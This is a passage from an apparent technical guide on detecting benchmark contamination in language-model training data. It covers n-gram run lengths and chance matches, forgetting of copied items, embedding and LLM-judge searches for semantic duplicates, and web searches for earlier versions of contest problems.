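Searching several corpora adds little if they contain the same documents. Li and colleagues planned to check their problems against the arXiv portions of three open training collections, RedPajama, Dolma and ProofPile-2 (arXiv is a site where researchers post papers). They found that Dolma's arXiv files correspond one for one to RedPajama's, and that ProofPile-2 contains the same documents in the same order. Every problem had the same number of matches in RedPajama as in ProofPile-2. If they hadn't noticed the overlap, they might have reported one clean result as three separate ones.

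They also searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. This search flagged 16 of the 4,027 problems, compared with 174 for RedPajama's arXiv portion, and only about five of the 16 were new. The problems came from arXiv papers, so a corpus of papers was the obvious place to look. A builder whose items are based on news reports or textbooks would need a corpus that contains those.

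A corpus must also be recent enough to include the items' sources. RedPajama's arXiv portion ends in March 2023, but two-thirds of the papers behind Li and colleagues' problems date from 2024 or 2025. Problems from those papers could not match their sources, so passing the check doesn't show whether a newer model was trained on those papers. Web indexes also fall behind. The latest crawl on Infini-gram mini's page dates from mid-2025, while Foppiano (2026) announced Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl.

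Developers also filter raw crawls before training on them, which can increase the proportion of benchmark text. Common Crawl's blog reports that Gaperon's developers, who built a set of English–French models, found that neural quality filters consistently gave benchmark samples some of their highest ratings. This may help explain why DCLM-baseline, a filtered corpus, has higher rates for MMLU and ARC-Challenge than any single crawl in the table. DCLM-baseline is also larger than those crawls and draws on about a decade of crawl data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering.

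Builders who search only the web will also miss synthetic training text that developers have not published. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pre-training data are synthetic. Among its datasets, the second-highest match rate, 0.017% of documents, was in text that a model had written from retrieved web pages. The team released much of this data, so builders can add it to their reference corpora. If a developer releases nothing, builders can ask it to run the search or assume that its data resembles the open corpora.

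## Clean items wrongly discarded and what that does to the test

The more corpora a builder searches, the more likely a clean item is to match something. A flagged item may share only a stock phrase with the corpus, or the corpus may contain only the passage the item's writer worked from. The match may also be a real copy of the item that no longer helps any model. A builder with a surplus can discard such items and still have enough, but discarding them can change what the benchmark measures.

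### Stock phrases

Questions in a technical field tend to be worded alike. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *QCBench*, compared 350 chemistry calculation problems with about 5,000 texts from two other benchmarks and a training dataset. Their check for shared four-word runs flagged 191 problems (55%) at a lenient threshold, with matches including "calculate the number of" and "the molecular mass of". As they raised the threshold, the number flagged fell to 61, then 13, then 1. They read the closest matches and concluded that none was contamination.

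The same check could not have found the most likely leaks. It did not search the web for the 250 problems, out of 350, that came from published benchmarks such as MMLU, which many models have probably seen. A check can therefore flag a large share of problems and still detect few of the leaked ones.

### Matches to a source passage

GPT-3's developers flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks as possibly contaminated. In every match they inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. The test supplies the passage anyway, so training on it gives the model some background but no answers to recall.

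In *Latxa*, a report on a family of Basque language models, Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in 16,774 practice questions for public-service exams. Many cite laws, directives and government offices that also appear on public web pages. At a run length of nine words, the median for these questions, 7.1% of the items long enough to test matched the training data. At 15 words, the figure was 0.1%. The team looked through the matches and saw no exam answers.

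These matches are harmless in a test of knowledge, because candidates are supposed to study the law. They might not be harmless in a test of legal reasoning, so the builder has to read the matching text.

Training on a test's text without the answers can still raise a model's score a little. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch with and without benchmark text. On SQuAD, a reading test scored out of 100 by word overlap with the right answer, the model trained without benchmark text got 9.1. Adding the test's text raised this to 9.8, and also adding the questions and answers raised it to 11.5. But on a sentiment test, the text alone helped more than the text with answers. These models were very weak, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones.

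### Real copies that a model has forgotten

An item with a copy in the training data is contaminated by definition, even if the model gains nothing from the copy. Discarding the item is wasteful only if no model that takes the test would benefit from having seen it.

The best-known evidence that models can forget such copies comes from *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025), though several later experiments qualify it. The team measured training length in units of 20 tokens per model parameter, a common rule of thumb called "Chinchilla" after the model that popularised it. For their 124-million-parameter model, one unit was about 2.5 billion tokens. They inserted benchmark questions during the second unit, some of them 144 times, and then continued training on fresh text. After five more units, the model did no better on those questions than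 on questions it had never seen.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. With a learning rate γ and a decay setting λ, each step keeps a fraction 1 − γλ of what earlier updates contributed, so about e^(−γλT) remains after T steps. If γ is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, it takes about 100,000 steps to reduce an update's direct contribution to 5%. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that Llama 3 405B, a large Meta model, has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data.

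They also tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, by inserting four benchmarks four times each partway through its training. Scores rose by 17 points on average. Training for 13% of the remaining steps removed 87% of that gain, but about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks.

Forgetting depended on new text. When the small model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, it kept some of the advantage. Copies spread evenly through training also had a stronger effect than copies bunched near the end. Copies of a question that many websites repeat would probably be spread out in this way.

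Later experiments give benchmark builders less reason to rely on forgetting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the forgetting experiment and again found a large decline, but questions inserted 144 times kept a statistically significant advantage after five more units of training.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, studied how fine-tuning affects models that seem to have forgotten the test items they saw in training. They put five copies of the test items from GSM8K and MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks, near the start of 25 billion tokens of additional training. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. They then trained both on separate, uncontaminated practice problems. The contaminated models moved ahead by more than 2 points in all but one case, and the lead reached 4 points for the smallest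 model. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, they led only on the contaminated benchmark. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, some of the advantage extended to a comparable clean benchmark. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the error bars do not cover variation between training runs.

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that up to ten copies of a competition mathematics test in the training data barely changed models' scores, while about 100 copies made the scores nearly perfect. The models had at most 344 million parameters and scored almost zero without contamination, so they had little skill for a few copies to add to. Even one copy made the reference solutions easier for the models to predict. Fine-tuning on practice problems then made heavily contaminated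 models worse at predicting those solutions, so fine-tuning does not always help models recover what they memorized.

A builder screening items for future models cannot know how much new text a model will train on after it sees a copied item, or how developers will fine-tune the model. So it is safer to discard real copies and try to save the items that matched only a stock phrase or a harmless passage.

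### How run length affects chance matches

Li and colleagues estimated how often their wireless-communication problems matched a corpus by chance. Their reference corpus ends in March 2023, so problems from newer papers cannot match their own sources there, and any match must come from some other document. They computed the flag rate for these newer problems at five run lengths, using the 800 problems in their test set.

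| Run length in words | Items with no match, of 800 | Flagged, papers newer than the corpus | Flagged, older papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 264 | 64.5% | 74.9% |
| 10 | 600 | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| 12 | 745 | 6.8% | 7.2% |
| 13 | 770 | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| 15 | 790 | 1.3% | 1.0% |

With 8-word runs, the check flagged nearly two-thirds of the items that could not match their source. With 13-word runs, it flagged about one in thirty.

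The rate for newer papers is only a proxy for the false-positive rate. A research group may reuse a paragraph from an older paper that might reveal something useful about the problem, and counting that match as chance would overstate the false-positive rate. Newer papers may also use terms that hardly existed before 2023, so older papers may have more chance matches than the proxy suggests.

A low flag rate may mean that the check is missing sources as well as avoiding chance matches. The corpus contains about 1.6 million arXiv records, so it probably includes many of the older source papers, yet 13-word runs flagged only 5.6% of the items from those papers (last column). A language model had turned the papers into structured problems, probably changing enough of the wording to break most long matches.

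Of the benchmark's 4,027 problems, 3,853 (95.7%) had no 13-word match. Removing the 30 flagged items from the 800-item test set changed every model's score by less than 1 percentage point, with differences from −0.86 to +0.46. But the flagged items were only 3.75% of the test set. If a model got 86.5% of the unflagged items right and every flagged one, the flagged items would raise its overall score by 3.75% of the remaining 13.5 points, or 0.51 points. The five leading models could have gained at most between 0.31 and 0.51 points. Li and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as a limit on the effect of the overlap they detected and say it has too little statistical power to test for contamination.

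### Why another study favours shorter runs

In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) took a different view of run length. They searched the training data of seven open models for items from 13 benchmarks. For each method of flagging items, they subtracted a model's score on the unflagged items from its score on the whole benchmark. They called the difference the estimated performance gain and assumed that a method with a larger gain is better at finding contamination. They named the whole procedure ConTAM.

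On almost every benchmark, matching only runs longer than eight tokens missed items on which models seemed to have an advantage. One example is Llama 1 65B, the largest model in the study, on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. Ten-token runs matched 33.8% of the items and eight-token runs matched 67.9%. The estimated gain peaked at about 4 points with runs of ten tokens or more, but was at least 10 points with eight-token runs and the best scoring rule.

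One GSM8K problem shows that a useful match can be too short for a search for 13-word runs to detect. The problem is to find how many wheels are needed for "57 cars and 73 motorcycles", and the closest training text mentions 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. Only the two larger of the four Llama models solved the problem. Singh and colleagues think the match is probably real, but caution that one item proves little.

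The same study also found many chance matches, in which phrases such as "a mosaic with chips of" linked mathematics problems to unrelated text. The study's preferred method therefore scores an item only by its longest match, as a share of the item's length, so that scattered phrases do not add up. For the Llama models, the share that best separated helpful matches from unhelpful ones was 8% or 9% on MMLU and between 13% and 23% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

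Both results can hold because the two teams flagged items differently and tested items of very different lengths. Li and colleagues flagged a problem if any run of words matched, and each of their long problems contains about 127 runs of 13 words, or about 132 runs of eight. If each eight-word run had a 0.8% chance of matching something by accident, and the runs matched independently, an item with 132 runs would have a 65% chance of at least one match. An item with three would have a 2% chance. Overlapping runs do not match independently, so these figures are rough, but they show why eight words can be far too short for a wireless problem and reasonable for a brief question.

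PIQA has many short questions. Bordt and colleagues quote one about how to close a cabinet, and the answer is to push the door shut. The question and answer together have ten words, so they contain three eight-word runs and no 13-word run. The teams also counted in different units, and an eight-token run is often shorter than eight words.

The small score changes on the wireless benchmark are consistent with the larger gains on PIQA, because the 30 flagged items in the wireless benchmark could not have produced a gain that large.

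Builders can measure chance matches on their own items instead of borrowing a run length. If some candidates come from sources newer than the corpus, the wireless method works directly. Etxaniz and colleagues reported matches at several run lengths, based on how long each benchmark's items were, instead of choosing one. Choosing a threshold by score gain is harder for a new benchmark, because it requires models with known training data and enough flagged items to compare.

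### When the discarded items are easier

Models may do better on flagged items because those items are easier, which is a weakness in ConTAM's measure for anyone who discards matching items. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that a poorly chosen method could select easy items.

GPT-3's developers flagged 29% of the items in PIQA as possibly contaminated, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the rest. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. The developers therefore suspected that items workers had copied from web pages might simply be easier, although they could not prove it. The effect was clearer in a word-reversal test, where many of the flagged items were palindromes such as "kayak", which read the same backwards. Removing them made the test harder, and the lower score looked like contamination.

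Questions on common topics or with standard phrasing are the most likely to match text in a large corpus, and they are often the easiest. Suppose a builder has 1,000 clean biology questions, half on common topics such as photosynthesis and half on obscure ones. A model gets 90% of the common questions right and 60% of the obscure ones, for an overall score of 75%. The check, by chance, flags 40% of the common questions and 5% of the obscure ones.

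| Topic | Candidates | Survivors | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 500 | 300 | 90% |
| Obscure | 500 | 475 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 775 | 75% before filtering, 71.6% after |

The score falls by 3.4 points although no item was contaminated. Filtering has turned a balanced biology test into one mostly about obscure topics, but the builder might conclude that it removed an unfair advantage.

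The wireless benchmark may show a mild version of this. When Li and colleagues kept only the 264 items with no eight-word match, four of the five leading models scored between 1.3 and 2.5 points lower than on the full test, and the fifth hardly changed. Most of the discarded items had probably matched by chance, so the remaining items may be a little harder. Contamination among the discarded items or noise in such a small set could also explain the drop.

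### Keeping the mix of items stable

The most direct remedy is to set a quota for each combination of topic and difficulty before the check runs. In the biology example, the builder could use 300 common and 300 obscure questions, and the model would score 75% again. Topics with many matches would need more candidates to fill their quotas.

Quotas correct only the differences that the builder measures. Suppose the flagged photosynthesis questions were easier than the other common ones, so that the model scored 95% on them and about 87% on the others. The model would then score about 73% on the balanced test, still below the original 75%. Difficulty ratings can also mislead. If the builder rates an item as easy because a model answers it correctly, a hard item that the model has memorised will go into the easy group. Ratings from people, or simple features such as the number of steps in a solution,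 avoid that problem.

The builder should also compare the discarded items with the survivors. Differences in subject, length or question type will show which quotas are missing. Testing people on a sample of both groups can help to show whether a model scores higher on the discarded items because they are easier or because it has memorised them. If people also do better on the discarded items, those items are probably easier, and the model's higher score is only weak evidence of contamination. Comparing a large model with a much smaller one, as GPT-3's developers did, is cheaper but less conclusive, because small models can memorise too.

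When a paper is newer than the reference corpus, most of its matches should be due to common phrasing. If models do better on the flagged problems from these papers than on the unflagged ones, the difference roughly estimates how much easier common phrasing makes an item. The estimate needs many flagged items, so matching on eight-word runs would work better than matching on 13-word runs.

Finally, a builder can label matching items instead of deleting them. Li and colleagues published the number of matches for every problem and whether it passes at each run length they tested, so users can apply a stricter or looser rule without rebuilding the benchmark. They also offer a lenient version that allows matches in up to two documents and keeps 99.0% of the problems. Where licences permit, they published samples of the matching text. Readers can use these records to spot false alarms quickly.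 When the team ran its program on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the item with the most matches had 78 across 12 documents, all from a generic arithmetic sequence.

Labeling the flagged items doesn't keep them out of the score if someone reports a single number for the full set. A builder with surplus items can avoid this by filling the main test with unflagged items, chosen by quota, and keeping the flagged ones as a separate set for comparison.

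## Finding items that are known in other words

A search for matching words misses any leak that uses different ones. Suppose a candidate item reads: "A baker sells 14 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. Each loaf costs 3 euros. How much money does the baker take that day?" The answer is 126 euros. The training data might contain any of these texts, each with its answer:

| Text in the training data | Relation to the item | Longest run of shared words |
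|---|---|---|
| "In the afternoon a bakery sold double the 14 loaves it had sold before noon. At 3 euros a loaf, what were the day's takings?" | Paraphrase | 3 |
| "Ein Bäcker verkauft morgens 14 Brote und nachmittags doppelt so viele. Jedes Brot kostet 3 Euro. Wie viel nimmt er am Tag ein?" | Translation | 1 |
| "Before lunch 14 coaches reach a castle, and twice as many come after lunch. Each coach carries 3 guides. How many guides come?" | Same problem in a new story | 4 |

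The item contains 17 runs of 13 words, and none of the three texts shares even a five-word run with it. All three are semantic duplicates, which pose or solve the same task in different words.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this problem early on in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They used a language model to reword or translate items from MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval (a set of 164 programming tasks), and models trained on the new versions scored far higher on the originals. A search for ten-word runs found none of the reworded MMLU items, partly because the procedure tests each rewording with a detector such as n-gram matching and asks for another version if the detector catches it. The result still shows that a model can easily produce duplicates that a wording check won't find.

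### Searching by meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

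Some builders rely on this comparison alone. *EternalMath* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates research-level mathematics problems from theorems in recent papers. It first removes exact copies of known problems, then discards any candidate whose cosine similarity to an item in a public benchmark exceeds 0.85.

A single cut-off is simple to apply but hard to choose. Yang and colleagues found that questions resemble each other much more in some MMLU subjects than in others. With a cut-off of 0.8, the search worked for abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions. Lowering it to 0.4 would have flagged many unrelated algebra questions.

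Embeddings may also reflect a problem's topic more than its structure. *TinyGSM* (2023), which describes a training set of generated arithmetic problems, rejected embedding similarity for this reason after examining the embeddings of a small code model. In the example above, an unrelated problem about a baker's leftover loaves might score higher than the one about coaches. Newer embedding models may do better, but a builder should test the chosen model on pairs like these before trusting a cut-off.

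The rule in *EternalMath* also compares candidates only with other benchmarks. Each problem is based on a theorem from a paper that a developer could have included in training data, and the rule would not detect that.

### Adding a judge

Yang and colleagues proposed using embeddings only to find suspects:

1. For each benchmark item, retrieve the *k* training texts with the most similar embeddings.
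2. Show each pair to a strong language model, such as GPT-4, and ask whether the two are the same problem.
3. Flag the item if the model says yes to any pair.

The judge can recognise that the problems about coaches and loaves require the same sum, and that two problems about bakers do not. The embedding search limits the pairs the judge must compare, because there are too many combinations of items and documents to check them all.

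They tested the methods on three MMLU subjects, using 100 duplicate pairs and 100 random pairs for each test. The table gives the range of F1 scores across subjects, where 1 is a perfect score. F1 combines the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates with the share of real duplicates that the method flags.

| Method | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-word runs | 0 | 0 |
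| Ordinary embeddings, cut-off 0.5 | 0.805–0.985 | 0–0.179 |
| Multilingual embeddings, cut-off 0.5 | 0.111–0.985 | 0.939–1 |
| Embedding search plus judge | 0.940–0.970 | 0.950–0.990 |

Only the combined method worked in every case. The test was easier than a real search, though, because random pairs usually have little in common. In a real search, the judge gets only the closest texts, so most non-duplicates are still very similar to the item.

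In real training sets, the method found rewordings that nobody had planted. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming examples written by an OpenAI model, contained versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 tasks (12.8%). One was to add up the numbers from 1 to *n*. The model may have reproduced the task from HumanEval or written a common exercise independently. In either case, a benchmark builder has reason to discard the item, because the training text contains the same task with a solution.

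Other developers have adopted the two stages to clean training data. *MegaScience* (2025), which presents a collection of science questions for training, retrieved the five most similar benchmark items for each question and used a Llama model to check whether any was a paraphrase. A benchmark builder would instead retrieve the closest texts in a reference corpus for each candidate item.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

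Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) reported the largest search of this kind in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They chose Olmo 3 because its training data is public. They embedded a 1% random sample of the pretraining data and all the data used to refine the model afterwards, about 260 gigabytes of text by their count. The main reason for sampling is the compute needed to embed a whole corpus.

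They looked for duplicates of items from four benchmarks. MBPP contains short Python tasks, and the CodeForces set contains harder problems from a programming competition site. MuSR contains long murder mysteries that a program generated from logic trees, and ZebraLogic contains grid puzzles.

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, compared each MBPP and CodeForces item with 100 of the most similar texts in each of five datasets, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that Flash flagged. All the MBPP items and 75.9% of the CodeForces items had at least one semantic duplicate. Checking only the closest match would have found a duplicate for 28.4% of the CodeForces items.

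No text had a cosine similarity much above 0.4 to any mystery in the MuSR benchmark, and reading the closest matches turned up no duplicates. There were few rewordings of puzzles from the ZebraLogic benchmark, but the reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed that error.

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs they had found. Searching for shared 50-character strings, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, removed the most, 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. The matching filter described in *Olmo 3* removed 5.8% and 0.1%. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

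### A rate over pairs is not a detection rate over items

These percentages show that wording checks miss most semantic duplicates, but not how many contaminated items a benchmark builder would miss. A builder can drop an item after finding one duplicate of it, while a developer cleaning training data has to remove every duplicate.

Suppose ten items have 20 duplicates each, making 200 pairs, and a wording check catches eight of the pairs, or 4%. The check has flagged 80% of the contaminated items if the eight pairs belong to eight different items, but only 10% if they all belong to one. Calculating the detection rate used here therefore requires counting the items with at least one caught pair.

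The judge's errors also add up across pairs. To measure these errors, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 examples by hand. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled as exact or equivalent. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training text posed a broader problem that included the benchmark item. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in any category as duplicates.

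They conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds. This is partly reasonable, because they searched only 1% of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. But an item counts as duplicated if the judge accepts any of up to 500 pairs, so even rare false matches can inflate the figures. If the judge wrongly accepted one pair in 200, and its errors were independent, an item with no duplicates would have a 39% chance of a false match after 100 judgments and 92% after 500.

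The judge's errors hardly matter for MBPP, because about 40% of the pairs sampled from the most similar 0.1% of texts were duplicates, far more than errors could explain. The CodeForces figure of 75.9% is less certain. The study confirmed 1,150 duplicate pairs for 468 problems, out of as many as 234,000 judgments, and an error rate of half a percent would produce about that many false matches. The judge accepted none of the 46 CodeForces pairs that people had labelled as merely related or unrelated, but 46 pairs are too few to rule out such a rate. The second judge should have removed many false matches, and about a quarter of the confirmed pairs are near copies or plain paraphrases, which are hard to mistake. So the 75.9% probably reflects many real duplicates, but it could be too high or too low.

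Choosing *k* involves the same trade-off. Judging 100 texts per candidate catches duplicates further down the list, but if the judge wrongly marks 5% of pairs as matches, almost every clean candidate will fail. With five texts per candidate, about 23% of clean candidates would fail. Having a second model or a person confirm each match before discarding the item would save many of these clean candidates.

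### What training on duplicates does to scores

Finding a duplicate does not show that it helped the model. Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether duplicates help by fine-tuning models on semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark's items and evaluating them on both halves.

In one experiment, the researchers tried to use a realistic number of duplicates. For MBPP, 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to an item were duplicates of it, so they estimated that 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in every 10,000 training texts, duplicate any given item. They applied this rate to MuSR, which had no natural duplicates to confuse the result. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. The table gives accuracy after ten passes through this training set on the other 125 mysteries, which had no duplicates in it.

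| Model | Trained without duplicates | Trained with duplicates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 |

The models could not have remembered answers to these mysteries from the added duplicates. They had become better at MuSR's type of problem. Spiesberger and colleagues call such an improvement shallow generalization when it doesn't extend to related benchmarks.

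The dose of duplicates is realistic only in a limited sense, because it comes from simple programming tasks, which are more common online than the contrived murder mysteries used in the experiment. Because every mystery in one half had duplicates, MuSR-style stories made up 5% of the training set. For Olmo, there was no gain after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

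Other experiments, with a larger dose, gave mixed results. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates alone raised its MuSR accuracy from 66% to about 86–88% on both halves. On ZebraLogic, rewordings barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. On MBPP, rewritten solutions raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the items they duplicated and 7.2 points on the rest. Training on non-duplicates with similar embeddings produced no real gain on any of the three benchmarks, so a shared topic was not enough to raise accuracy.

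### Contamination or ordinary learning?

The definition of a duplicate affects how alarming the prevalence figures are. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training problem as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the benchmark item, which includes more general problems and those with a different story but the same algorithm. The second judge had even looser instructions and could accept a text that supplied significant insight for a major part of the solution.

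One of their MBPP examples matches an item to training text about a different problem. The item's task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The task in the training text is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. A method for the second task also solves the first if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but a model that has learned the method still has to work out this conversion.

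They sorted a large sample of the duplicates by type:

| Relation to the benchmark item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Translation into another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Opposite version of the same problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem statement, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

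Near copies, paraphrases and translations make up 27% of the CodeForces duplicates and 30% of the MBPP ones. That is about 312 CodeForces pairs, so at most two-thirds of the 468 problems could have a duplicate this close, and fewer if some problems have several. MBPP items typically had tens of duplicates each, so most would probably still have at least one under a stricter definition. The last row is hard to interpret because it could include both the coach version of the baker problem and pairs that share only a well-known technique.

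The argument for calling all of this contamination is that a score should predict how a model will do on problems it has not seen, and it cannot do that if the training data contains the same problems with different surface details. The MuSR experiments support this view, since scores rose by about 20 points while accuracy on True Detective, another set of mysteries, stayed flat. But Olmo 3 was close to guessing on True Detective, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there.

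However, applying a known method to a new problem is what people usually mean by learning. A programmer who has practised summing consecutive numbers and then recognises the binary-string problem has not cheated. Training and test problems often resemble each other even when nothing has leaked. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) notes that the official training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, contains many problems similar in concept or structure to test items. The MBPP experiment also fits this view. Training on duplicates raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model had learned something about programming that was useful beyond MBPP.

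Spiesberger and colleagues raise a related objection to their own argument. Developers may want to cover every common task in training, and a model trained this way could be useful even if it generalizes poorly to unfamiliar tasks. They reply that developers should then say openly that the test problems are no longer new, and that covering many tasks may still differ from handling new ones.

Some cases are borderline. Yang and colleagues found an age puzzle that appears in both the training and test sets of GSM8K with only the names and numbers changed, and left open whether this is contamination. The training text does not contain the test answer, but a model could memorise the steps and substitute the new numbers.

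The disagreement is largely about what the benchmark should measure. Practising routine Python functions is fair preparation for MBPP if it tests whether a model can write them, but having seen an algorithm in a problem with a different story undermines CodeForces if it tests whether a model can devise that algorithm. Under the definition of contamination used here, a paraphrase with its solution contaminates the item, whereas a text that teaches a general method usually does not. A builder can ask the judge to name how the item and the text are related instead of answering yes or no, discard the close duplicates, and decide about the rest according to the skill the benchmark claims to test.

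### When every candidate has a duplicate

The surplus strategy works only if some candidates are clean. If every candidate in a domain has a semantic duplicate, a perfect meaning-level check rejects all of them, and making more candidates of the same kind does not help.

An imperfect check makes this harder to notice. Suppose a builder writes 10,000 short programming tasks like those in MBPP, each with a duplicate somewhere in the corpus, and the check detects 95% of them. The 500 tasks that pass are enough for a benchmark, but all of them are contaminated, because the check simply missed their duplicates. If very few tasks pass, the builder should therefore suspect that those are contaminated too.

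The result for MuSR suggests that in other domains it is still possible to write items that have no match in known text. Long items with many interacting details are less likely to match existing text by chance than a request to reverse a list. Within a domain, the check will also remove more of the easier items. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates more often for the easier CodeForces problems, so removing duplicated problems would make the remaining test harder, as removing chance matches can.

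Models may still have an advantage on the items that remain after a builder removes those with duplicates. In the MuSR experiments, training on duplicates of some mysteries also improved models' performance on mysteries that had no duplicates. Avoiding this requires a different type of task, since the same training would also help models on new items of the same type.

### Retrying until the wording check passes

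Builders who generate items with a language model can check each one immediately and ask for another if it fails. If the check compares only wording, this loop may select paraphrases of known items, because it rejects a close copy of a familiar problem but accepts the same problem in new words on the next attempt.

How the builder handles a rejected item matters a lot. Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidates, of which 900 are new and 100 are versions of known items. The wording check flags 70 of the known items and none of the new ones. It passes the other 30 known items, which are already paraphrases.

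| What the builder does with the 70 flagged items | Known items in the final 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Discards them and generates unrelated replacements | about 32 |
| Asks the model to revise each one until it passes | 100 |

After revision, all 100 known items remain, and the wording check can no longer find any of them. Repeating the same prompt could have a similar effect if the model keeps returning to one famous problem.

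This is an argument about how such a loop could behave, and the numbers are invented. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who deliberately used the same loop to produce paraphrases that a detector cannot catch. However, they told their model to reword a known item, whereas a benchmark builder asks for a new one. The rewordings in CodeAlpaca suggest that models sometimes produce known tasks without being asked to, but they don't show how often retries make this worse. A low match rate doesn't show that the items are new, either. Only 22 of the 11 million questions in *TinyGSM* shared a 13-word run with GSM8K's test set, but the count could be this low whether the model wrote new problems or reworded old ones.

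Rewording an exposed item also does little to stop a model from benefiting from it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, trained ten models on original benchmark items and then tested them on updated versions. They measured resistance, the share of updated questions on which a model's result was the same before and after this training. None of the 16 kinds of update that preserved the question's meaning gave significantly higher resistance than the unchanged items on every benchmark. On GSM8K, after mild contamination, replacing words with synonyms gave a resistance of 0.748, the same as leaving the items unchanged.

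Updates that changed the meaning did better. When a model wrote different questions based on old ones from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, resistance rose significantly on both, although the new questions were sometimes much harder or had wrong answers. This is a reason to replace a flagged item with a different task rather than reword it. The safest procedure is to discard the flagged item, its prompt and its source passage, start again from different material, and run the meaning-level check on everything that passes the wording check. Recording how many attempts each item took would let the builder test whether items that needed several attempts have more semantic duplicates than those that passed first time.

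## Searching the open web for candidate items

Checks for wording and meaning can find only what is in the reference corpus. A fixed corpus has a cutoff date and leaves out many forum posts, lecture notes and solution manuals that a developer might collect. Some builders therefore also search the live web, using either an ordinary search engine or a research agent. A research agent is a language model that runs searches, opens pages and reports what it finds.

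Searching the live web can't replace searching the older corpora. Suppose the teacher who copied the ferry problem onto a class blog has since deleted the blog. A model may have trained on the page, and an old crawl may still contain it, but a search engine probably won't return it.

### What a search can find that an n-gram index cannot

An n-gram index finds pages that repeat an item's words. Search engines can match related words and similar meanings as well, sometimes with embeddings like those described earlier. An agent can also restate a problem in other notation or read through a long exam paper to check whether it contains the problem.

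Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research, an OpenAI agent, to look for earlier versions of problems from two 2025 high-school mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. They list pages with similar problems for eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. An outside researcher reported two of the AIME pages, so a single agent's search may miss some earlier versions.

The first AIME problem is to find the sum of all bases *b* above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b*, those numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. On the matching Quora page, the question is which bases *b* make *b* + 7 a divisor of 9*b* + 7. The condition is identical, but the two questions have so few words in common that a check for shared runs of words would miss the match.

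Other matches are looser. One AIME problem is to find the positive integers *n* for which *n* + 2 divides 3(*n* + 3)(*n*² + 9), and the page listed as its match is about divisors of *n*² + 27. The same trick solves both, but a model that had only memorised the page's answer would get the AIME problem wrong.

More than a quarter of the problems in a newly set contest had a close match online, even though the organisers check for originality. Balunovic and colleagues report that most of these problems were easier and that they did not affect the overall results. Leading models could probably have solved them anyway. A builder who collects new contest problems still has reason to search the web for each one.

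### How much a web search misses

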